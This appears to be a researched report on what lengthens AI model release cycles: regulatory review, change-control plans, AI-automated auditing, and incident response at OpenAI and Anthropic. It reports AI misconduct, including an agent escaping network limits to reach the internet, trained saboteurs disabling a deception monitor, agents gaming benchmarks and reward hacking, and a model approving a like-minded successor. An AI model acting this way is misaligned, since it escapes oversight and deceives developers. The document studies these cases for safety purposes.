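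Washenko (2026) wrote "So much for voluntary review" in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*. The criticism seems fair, because although OpenAI could presumably have refused, few companies would want to launch a model against the wishes of officials who had called it a security risk. A developer planning to release a model with strong hacking abilities should therefore expect to wait some weeks, even though no law requires it.

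If a developer used the order's full 30 days and then had a 15-day preview like GPT-5.6's, government review would add 45 days to the cycle time. The release interval could stay the same because reviews can overlap, but a company that finished a model every 16 days would have about three under review at once. The government would need enough testers for those three and for the models of every other leading developer.

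Officials concerned about cyberattacks are unlikely to care about a routine update to an autocomplete model. They are more likely to care about general post-training updates, because RL can improve a model's hacking abilities without any new pre-training. Version numbers are not a reliable guide to which updates deserve attention. GPT-5.6 was the one the government asked OpenAI to hold back, though its number suggests a minor revision of GPT-5.5.

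Congress may replace requests with legal requirements. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither it nor the two other main proposals to regulate frontier AI had become law by 4 December. If every modified version also needed approval, the agency's speed could limit how often the whole industry updates its models. California's existing frontier AI law requires developers to publish a report at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model, but does not require them to wait for approval.

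### Reports under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet those duties. Under the Code, a developer has to complete a full risk assessment and write a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a new model on the European market. The developer sends the report to the EU's AI Office but doesn't have to wait for approval, so the minimum wait is the time it needs to do the assessment properly.

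Outside evaluation could take up much of that time. The Code generally calls for independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators must have enough time for the risk they study and the method they use. If they needed 20 business days, or four weeks, the evaluation alone would last longer than the average gap between Google DeepMind's autumn releases, and far longer than the few days some outside testers had for o3.

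An update needs a new report when it materially undermines the developer's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the Code and with California's law, gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or connections to other systems that increase the risk, and a serious incident. If the developer makes the change deliberately, the Code requires it to finish the new assessment and report before release.

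The checks a small update must pass therefore depend largely on the meaning of "materially". A post-training update that greatly improved a model's ability to write malicious software would face roughly the same checks as a new model, while one that corrected a function's name would need no new report. The developer makes this judgment first and has a strong commercial reason to conclude that a change is minor.

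OpenAI's framework includes two precautions against mistakes. The company may run "light touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, though it doesn't promise to do so every time. It will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. In six months, a company that updated its model every 16 days would release about 11 updates, and one that did so every five hours would release about 876.

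OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update in three cases: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company with frequent releases could nearly always use the third exception, but the more capable model should have a report of its own. The exception would cause trouble only if the developer also treated that model as a minor update that didn't need one.

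### Full review and small exemptions

Supporters of full review point out that developers are bad at judging which updates are minor. Neither the update that made GPT-4o flatter users nor the ones that taught Composer to avoid risky edits would have seemed to need special review beforehand.

But reviewing every update for 30 days would cut Cursor's updates from about 1,750 a year to 12. Live training can't overlap its cycles, so the company would have to wait 30 days, release the update and collect new data before training the next one. Reviewers would see each change, but users would keep running into known faults for weeks, including security faults that a quick update could have fixed.

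Exempting small updates has the opposite problem. Suppose a company requires a full review when an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least 5 percentage points, and it retrains the model every day. If each update adds 0.2 points, none triggers a review. After six months, the score has risen by about 36 points without any review. A developer could deliberately split a large change this way to avoid review, but ordinary daily retraining would produce the same result by accident.

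As with gradual declines in quality, the remedy is to compare each update with an older version, in this case the last one that had a full review. If Δ is the total change allowed and d is the change per update, a new review is due after

n = Δ/d

updates. In the example, that is 5/0.2, or 25 days. If the changes were equally likely to raise or lower the score, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical number of updates would be closer to (Δ/d)², or 625. A model that isn't really becoming more dangerous would therefore seldom need a review.

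The test has to be precise enough for this to work. With 100 tasks and a success rate of about 50%, two equally capable versions typically differ by 7 points through chance alone, so the company couldn't reliably detect a 5-point change. With 1,000 tasks, the typical difference falls to 2.2 points. Software can run 1,000 short tasks every day, but running that many would be much harder if each took a model many hours.

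Measuring total change also helps only with abilities and behaviour that someone has thought to test. A time limit, like the six months in Anthropic's earlier policy, is useful too because it makes reviewers look again even when every score is steady. A developer could order a full review after a 5-point change or six months, whichever came first. The checks on each daily update would then take only as long as the automated tests.

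### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA decision before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For the most common kind of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. A company that wanted to retrain its scanner's software every month could not expect a decision on one version before the next was ready.

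In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. In its guidance on AI software, finalised in December 2024, the FDA calls such a plan a predetermined change control plan and divides it into three parts.

The first part of the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how it will make them, including which data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 95% of the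 tumours in a fixed set of test images. Retraining the software to find broken bones would be outside the plan and would need a new application.

A similar plan for a coding assistant might allow daily retraining on the suggestions that users accept and reject. Each version would have to pass a set of security tests, stay within 5 points of the last reviewed version's hacking score, and go first to 1% of users. A government agency or an independent reviewer could take 30 days to examine this procedure once. After that, each update would take hours, and a version that failed any test would need a full review or stay unreleased. The reviewer could also make its approval expire after six months, when the developer would have to defend the whole procedure again.

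This is probably the best available compromise for narrow products, but it is harder to apply to general models. A scanner has one purpose, so its manufacturer can list the improvements it expects to make. In live training, developers choose the reward and find out afterwards what the model has learned. Cursor, for example, could not have listed among its planned changes that its model would ask more questions to avoid risky edits.

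The plan for an AI model would therefore have to limit the results of training instead of listing the changes. It could allow any change to the weights as long as the model stayed within set limits on a list of tests. For Tab, which only suggests edits to code, a fairly short list might be enough. A general chatbot would need tests for everything from medical advice to its effect on lonely users. If OpenAI had written such a plan in early 2025, it would have let the flattering GPT-4o through, because the list would not have included a test for flattery.

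## How much testing and review AI can take over

Even when a regulator has approved a retraining plan in advance, someone still has to write the tests, read the results, review the code and decide whether to release. If AI systems did this work, most of the hours people spend on it would disappear from the cycle. But they might also produce so many new versions, tests and reports that human checking became the new source of delay.

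### What OpenAI's agents do for its researchers

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. An agent-workday is eight hours of a coding agent's running time, regardless of what the agent achieves, so an agent that runs for 16 hours and fails still counts as two. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output for every day that researchers worked, but it doesn't measure output.

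Other figures measure results more directly. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then. Agents succeeded more often than in January, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A short intervention can cause a long delay. If an agent stops at 7 p.m. with a question that takes five minutes to answer, and the researcher doesn't see it until 9 a.m., the task is delayed by 14 hours.

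The clearest saving is in troubleshooting. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours because so few people came. A researcher whose training run crashes may no longer have to wait for a colleague's help. But agents do very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

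### AI systems that write tests, audit models and try repairs

Anthropic has published several systems that automate parts of the testing stage. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes one that writes tests. A researcher specifies a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. AI models then write scenarios that might bring it out, play the user, and score the tested model's behaviour from 1 to 10. The researcher checks some samples and adjusts the settings before running the full test. The team produced tests of four behaviours and ran them on 16 models in only a few days. One of the four was a form of sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch checks had not covered in April 2025.

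To check Bloom, the team instructed ten models to behave oddly and compared them with ordinary versions. Bloom told them apart in nine cases. In the tenth, the odd behaviour was self-promotion, and the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. The results also depended on which model played the user. One odd model was instructed to become increasingly upbeat. When GPT-5 played the user, this model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary version, compared with about six points when other models did, so a developer who tested only with GPT-5 could have missed the behaviour.

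Searching for unknown problems is harder. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations at once. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but it also left people with many suspicious transcripts to review. Another agent, which tried to uncover a model's hidden goal, succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. This takes more computing power but little extra time, so it is useful when the cycle is short.

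Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how much a human reviewer adds to automated auditing. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work. One of them, for example, switched off a safety monitor's ability to detect deception when asked to stop the monitor from crashing. The team mixed these models with two harmless ones and ran Petri, an auditing agent that Anthropic has also used to study its released models, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results and identified all five correctly.

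Petri's overall reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its final summaries left it out, and it was hard to see in the average scores, which also covered many other kinds of odd behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading all 2,100 at five minutes each would have taken 175 hours, so Petri saved nearly all of the human time but could not do the job alone.

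The saboteurs made no effort to hide, so a subtler one might take far longer than two hours to find. But the test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. Petri alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the team had compared them with the released Sonnet 4.5. Such failures to use available evidence are not unusual. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing agents on 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that the agents often failed to use relevant evidence their tools had turned up.

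AI can also speed up repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents a small model with a known failing, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score from a separate program. The agents could see and build on each other's results for up to 48 hours.

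An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. On average, the agents needed six hours to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' methods reduced all ten failings, achieving 96% of the possible improvement on the reward hacking benchmarks but only 26% on the sycophancy benchmarks.

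These results suggest that a repair that now takes days might take hours if a benchmark already measures the fault. People still had to choose and check the benchmarks and guard against cheating, which monitors detected in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. For example, some agents built training data to imitate the benchmark. A repair made this way could pass its retest and still fail with users.

### Where the wait moved in software companies

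Ordinary software development shows what can happen when AI speeds up one stage and people still run the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

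The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company handled the extra reviewing mainly by using AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

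The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. People therefore handled the extra work mostly by approving more changes without comment, and there is no sign that they examined more of them closely.

Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, 90% of the pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. That time rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, He and colleagues found that those written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision.

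A simple model of a queue explains why a moderate increase in work can cause a large delay. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and a reviewer can handle μ a day, the average time from submission to decision is

T = 1/(μ − λ)

Suppose the reviewer can handle ten changes a day. If 4.5 arrive each day, each takes about a fifth of a day to get through review, including the wait. If AI doubles the number to nine, each takes a full day. At ten or more, the queue keeps growing until the company adds reviewers or lets some changes skip it, as this company did.

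Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the human reviews were unnecessary, because these measures miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain.

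*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more releases. With 30% more releases, a developer who used to release every 30 days would release about every 23 days.

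The economists explain this with a model in which AI-assisted work and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra AI work is useless without more human effort. Let X be the amount of AI-assisted work reaching a stage and H the human effort at that stage, both set to 1 before AI. If the two have equal weight, output is

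Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X rises to 2.8, a 180% increase, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited X would raise output by just 26%, whereas under Amdahl's law, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, it would double output. Faster code-writing therefore adds little to output in this model unless AI also takes over some of the human effort in H.

Human review probably explains only part of the gap, since developers may also put more changes into each release or see no reason to release more often. An AI company also has stronger reasons than a typical GitHub developer to automate its later stages. Even so, both studies suggest that a lab using AI mainly to produce more checkpoints will lengthen its testing queue.

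### How good AI reviewers are

AI can already review code changes in minutes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each of which had introduced a bug that someone later confirmed. The agents weren't told that there was a bug to find. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most important comments in 71.9% of cases, and each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. An agent running Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, named it in 47.7%.

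The researchers chose equal numbers of these bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, so the human catch rate of 50% can't show that AI reviewers are better than people. The benchmark also contains no bugs that everyone missed, and Yang and colleagues don't count the agents' false alarms.

The agents' success rates fell by up to 25.5% on two very large private codebases. There, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the other bugs in the private code required knowing the wider system or running the program. The code that trains and serves a frontier model is probably more like these private systems than a typical open-source project.

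### Whether AI testers share the model's blind spots

The main objection to AI testers is that they resemble the models they test. Developers train both on similar text with similar methods, and often use the same model for both jobs. If a model writes insecure code because it misclassifies the code as safe, a tester that makes the same error will approve it, and adding more testers of the same kind won't help.

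How much this matters depends on how closely their misses coincide. If two reviewers miss fractions m₁ and m₂ of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is φ, the fraction that both miss is

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, and 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

From Yang and colleagues' results, the correlation (φ) between one AI agent's misses and those of human reviewers works out at about 0.17, which means that people and AI mostly missed different bugs. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Both missed 17.9% of the bugs, compared with about 14% if their misses had been unrelated. The true correlation may be higher, since the data leave out bugs that neither ever found.

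AI reviewers seem to be more like each other than human reviewers are. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI system. This supports the objection only indirectly, because it measures what reviewers noticed, and two very thorough reviewers would also agree often. In Yang and colleagues' study, using several AI agents improved bug detection by only 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Prompting a single agent to explore more improved it by up to 5.8% and increased the cost by 10%.

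Some blind spots come from the way developers train their models. AI red-teamers may refuse to play a malicious user, or may play one badly. *ANCHOR* (2026) argues that existing automated audits therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophic misuse. AI code reviewers sometimes accepted misleading descriptions of a change, which is a particular concern if another AI wrote both the change and the description. In the worst case, a model with the goal of undermining Anthropic could deliberately approve a successor with the same goal, since the company uses its current models to help assess new ones.

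AI graders often agree closely with people when the question is narrow. Yang and colleagues used three models from different companies to decide whether a review had identified a known bug. On 40 samples, the models' verdicts scored 0.89 for agreement with human verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In Bloom, the best grader's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, also on 40 transcripts. Those samples are small. Even a grader that made no mistakes in 40 cases could have a true error rate as high as 7%.

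The customer-service study described earlier found much weaker agreement between AI graders and people on what people would like. An AI grader can therefore replace a person in checking an answer for known faults, but it is a poor substitute for asking users whether the answer helped them.

The usual reply is that human testers miss things too. Human reviewers of the same scientific paper raise few of the same points, which suggests that each misses much of what another would notice. OpenAI's staff tested the flattering version of GPT-4o by hand and still released it. The growing number of approvals without comment suggests that people also get tired. At AAAI-26, an AI conference that tried AI reviews, 49.4% of survey respondents said the AI review had missed points a person would probably have caught. But 34.4% of authors said it had raised important points that the human reviews left out,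 according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

This reply justifies using AI testers, but not using them alone. People and AI systems tend to miss different things, so replacing one of three human reviewers with AI loses little variety, while replacing all three loses a lot. A developer in a hurry can run the AI review first, then have people spend the few remaining hours on what the AI is likely to miss.

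### Which tasks still need people

The evidence supports a rough division of the human work in a cycle.

| Task | Can AI replace people? |
|---|---|
| Writing a test for a known fault | Now, if a person checks some samples |
| Scoring answers against a clear standard | Now |
| Troubleshooting training runs | Now, in most cases |
| Reviewing small, self-contained code changes | Now |
| Trying repairs for a fault that a benchmark measures | Now, with monitoring for cheating |
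| Reviewing changes that depend on the whole system | If developers trust AI judgement |
| Deciding which of thousands of transcripts matter | If developers trust AI judgement |
| Searching for unknown kinds of failure | If developers trust AI judgement |
| Deciding which behaviour is acceptable | Kept human by choice |
| Setting the level of acceptable risk | Kept human by choice |
| Giving final approval for a release | Kept human by choice |

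Trials of how much AI helps beginners fall outside this division, because people are their subjects.

Developers can build some of the trust that the middle group requires by planting faults and counting how many an AI auditor finds. The auditor would have to find about 60 faults of a given kind in a row for developers to be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such faults, so three saboteurs or ten planted behaviours are far too few. AuditBench comes closer with 56 models, but they share only 14 hidden behaviours, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

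Developers could also come to trust AI systems less. They often check a model's intentions by reading the reasoning it writes while working, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that this method was becoming less reliable. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If trust declined, people might take back some tasks even as AI systems became better at them.

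The tasks that people keep by choice need not take long. OpenAI says that its staff still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Suppose AI assistance shortened the 17-day testing stage described earlier to three days, with one day for the slowest test and half a day for each of the two repairs and two retests. If the committee that approves releases met weekly, the average wait for a meeting would be 3.5 days, longer than all the testing. An authorised person on call could make the same decision within hours. But someone approving updates every day would face the same pressure as the code reviewers who stopped leaving comments, and might approve them without looking closely.

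## What an incident adds: detection, rollback, investigation and pauses

Someone who approves updates every day will eventually approve a bad one. The delay this adds to the cycle depends on how long it takes to notice the problem, stop or reverse it, find its cause, and deploy a retrained version without the problem. Accounts of incidents often don't separate these four times.

Rollback ends the harm to users, but it also removes the update's improvements. If a retrained coding assistant breaks old programs and the developer withdraws it, users return to the version with the outdated function name. The company can truthfully report that it dealt with the incident in a day, even if the fix in the withdrawn update reaches users three weeks late.

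Better monitoring lets a developer notice problems sooner, and good engineering helps stop them quickly. How long it takes to find the cause depends mostly on how many things changed at once. Deploying a retrained version requires repeating the whole cycle, usually with at least one new test.

### How quickly a developer can stop a model

In an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, stopping a training run took much longer than detecting the problem. An AI agent in the run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, although it should have had no access to the live internet. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically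 but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

In August, OpenAI had described a rule for likely violations of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the rule covered this alert, stopping the run took five times as long as the rule allows.

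According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Staff have half an hour to make that decision, and if they use all of it, deciding will take about 50 times as long as stopping the job.

A developer could save that half hour by pausing first and investigating afterwards. If a monitor raises one false alarm a day and staff need 30 minutes to check it, the pauses would take up about 2% of a training run's time, which seems a small loss when an agent can do damage within minutes. The same rule would be much harder to accept for a product, because every false alarm would interrupt the service. Withdrawing a product also takes longer than stopping a research job. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back its flattering GPT-4o update without disrupting ChatGPT.

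### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Noticing a problem can take far longer than stopping it. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults worsened some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. The faults were in the software that serves the models to users, so Anthropic could fix them without retraining. They are useful evidence about noticing and diagnosing problems, but not about how long it takes to fix a problem by retraining.

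Willison (2025), a software blogger, quoted Anthropic's dates for two of the faults. One degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic opened an investigation around the start of September, nearly four weeks after the older fault began.

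Progress was faster after that. Anthropic fixed both faults for those models within about a week, but its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the investigation continued. On 12 September it announced that one of the faults had also affected an older model, Opus 3. Ten minutes later it reported that it had found the root causes of the quality problems and mitigated each one. It kept monitoring for five days before closing the incident on 17 September.

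A benchmark can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model normally succeeds at 80% of tasks, and a fault halves that rate for 1% of requests. The overall success rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points. By the A/B formula used earlier, detecting a drop that small takes about 160,000 attempts in each group. If users send a million requests a day, the fault affects 10,000 of those requests. Some users will complain, but their complaints are hard to separate from the usual ones. A benchmark may miss a serving fault altogether if the developer runs the benchmark on separate machines that don't have the fault.

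Overlapping faults are also harder to diagnose. When engineers fix one, complaints fall but don't stop, and at first they can't tell whether the fix was incomplete or a second fault remains.

### Finding the cause after frequent updates

If a fault in the weights lasted as long as the older Sonnet 4 fault, it would span 144 updates on Cursor's five-hour schedule. A developer that has kept every checkpoint and has a reliable test for the fault can find the update that introduced it in at most eight tests, by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This works badly if the model got slightly worse with each update, because no single update is responsible.

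After identifying the update that caused a fault, the developer still has to find out what in its data or rewards was responsible. If the update combined eight changes, the developer can train eight new versions, each with one change left out. If training takes ten days and testing two, and there are enough chips to train all eight at once, the developer has an answer in 12 days. But if two of the changes can each cause the fault alone, leaving out only one of them won't fix it. The developer then has to try leaving out pairs of changes, which takes another 12 days even if the versions for all 28 pairs train at once.

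A developer in a hurry can discard the whole bundle of changes and retrain without it. This avoids the investigation, but users lose every improvement in the bundle, and the fault may return when the developer tries one of those changes again.

Incidents involving agents often have two causes, a weakness in the security system and a tendency in the model to exploit it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows that a full explanation can take much longer than the first response. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* gives the dates. On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, halted its cybersecurity tests and began a wider investigation. It linked the activity to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, and the attack became public on 21 July. Four weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI was still preparing its technical report.

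The investigation identified four patterns of misaligned behaviour, including reward hacking and persistence at tasks that seemed impossible. Engineers can close a gap in network security without changing the model, but getting a model to give up at the right moment usually requires more training.

### Testing a retrained fix

A serious failure in use usually means the existing tests were inadequate, so the developer has to write new ones before it can tell whether retraining has worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a limited number of staff given access to a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment.

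Those new tests can mislead. In late September 2026, after OpenAI held back a model that had fallen short in safety tests, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warned that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem may not fix it. He wanted evidence that the improvement "holds beyond those tests", according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026).

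One precaution is to train on some of the recorded failures and test on the rest. This adds hardly any time, but the two sets may be so alike that the model can pass by learning only to recognise that kind of situation. A stronger test uses new situations written by people who haven't seen the training data. The writers could need several days, but they can work while the model trains.

Agents that work in groups may need further tests. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that testing each agent alone can't always predict how agents will behave together, and that group size can change how they behave. After an incident involving several agents, a developer would therefore have to retest a repaired agent in groups of different sizes. These tests can run in parallel, so they raise the cost more than they lengthen the cycle.

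### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

An incident can also delay unrelated updates. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which its rules required a pause. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach, although the breach had made them more urgent. So Astra's abilities might have been enough to stop the work even without the breach.

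During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and monitored more jobs. It now required stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code, and began to separate risky jobs from the internet so that one failed control would not let a model out.

Some projects were delayed for more than two weeks. Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI also stopped research jobs that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the jobs one at a time. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned RL run was on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible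 because later releases depended on the results.

The September pause was broader. After stopping the run whose agent had reached the internet, OpenAI halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. According to the company's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had proved false, which cast doubt on every other run that relied on the same restrictions. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI made the proposal for safety documentation described earlier.

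Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do further red-teaming. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted with tighter security and no internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. But Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) puts the decision to halt development just after 25 September. If only the affected run stopped on 20 September, most of the work was on hold for about six days.

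OpenAI decided not to resume training that one model. A developer that abandons a run three weeks in loses those three weeks as well as the time spent paused.

The two kinds of pause would have different effects on the overlapping schedule described at the beginning, in which each update takes 30 days. A pause starting on day 20 would come when update A is in testing and update B is about to start RL. A 14-day halt to RL alone would leave A's release on day 30 and move B's from day 45 to day 59. An 11-day halt to both training and evaluation would move A's release to day 41 and B's to day 56. The shorter pause would cause a total of 22 days of delay across the two updates, compared with 14 for the longer one.

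### Why reporting an incident need not delay a release

OpenAI has also set targets for how soon it tells the public about misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. The company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.

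These are deadlines for publishing information. They don't require a developer to hold back its next model until the report is out, or to have a fix ready when it publishes. In the September case, OpenAI published its report on the 25th, five business days after the incident, and the pause continued for six more days. The pause lasted that long because of the repairs and red-teaming, which would have taken the same time if OpenAI had published nothing.

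Legal reporting deadlines work the same way unless the law also forbids a release while officials consider the report. A small developer might lose a few days if the only engineers who can repair the fault also have to write the report, but a large one can assign the two jobs to different people.

Disclosure can still affect later releases indirectly, because customers or officials may demand changes once they learn of a fault, and other developers may check their own systems for it. With a very short cycle, though, the information may arrive after many more updates. Six business days span a weekend and so last at least eight calendar days, enough time for 38 updates at Cursor's pace. Some disclosures took far longer before OpenAI had these targets. The oldest of the six incidents it disclosed in September 2026 had happened in October 2025.

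### What incidents add on average

If C is the normal cycle time, p the chance that an incident interrupts a cycle and P the length of the pause, then

average cycle time = C + p × P

An 11-day pause in 5% of cycles adds 0.55 days, or about 13 hours, to the average cycle. That lengthens a 30-day cycle by about 2%, but it makes a five-hour cycle more than three and a half times as long.

This comparison is unfavorable to the faster developer, because pausing in 5% of cycles means pausing more often when cycles are shorter. A developer with a 30-day cycle would pause once for every 20 months of work, compared with once for every 100 hours of work with a five-hour cycle. The faster developer would then spend nearly three-quarters of its time paused, and no company would keep working that way for long.

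It is often more realistic to count incidents per day of work. If λ is that rate, then p = λC, and

average cycle time = C × (1 + λP)

If there is one 11-day pause for every 110 days of work, λP is 0.1, and cycles take 10% longer on average, whatever their normal length.

| Cycle time without incidents | Average with a pause in 5% of cycles | Average with a pause per 110 days of work |
|---|---|---|
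| 5 hours | 18.2 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 16 days | 16.6 days | 17.6 days |
| 30 days | 30.6 days | 33 days |

Which column applies depends on where incidents come from. If the risk comes from the total amount of change, splitting a month's training into 144 small updates leaves that risk about the same, and the last column is the better guide. If every release carries its own risk, perhaps because someone could load the wrong file or choose the wrong settings, frequent releases mean more incidents. Automating the release process reduces this per-release risk.

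OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Losing 25 days a year would leave 340 days for work and make the average cycle about 7% longer. This figure is very rough, since the August pause covered only some RL and the largest run was on hold for longer. The two pauses also came within a few months of each other, so they are weak evidence of the long-run rate. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, but Fried and Sabin note that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of the incidents. If the experts are right, pauses should become less frequent once developers have those controls.

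The 13-hour average also combines many updates that would not be paused with a few that would arrive 11 days late. A user waiting for a security fix would care much more about the risk of an 11-day delay than about the average.

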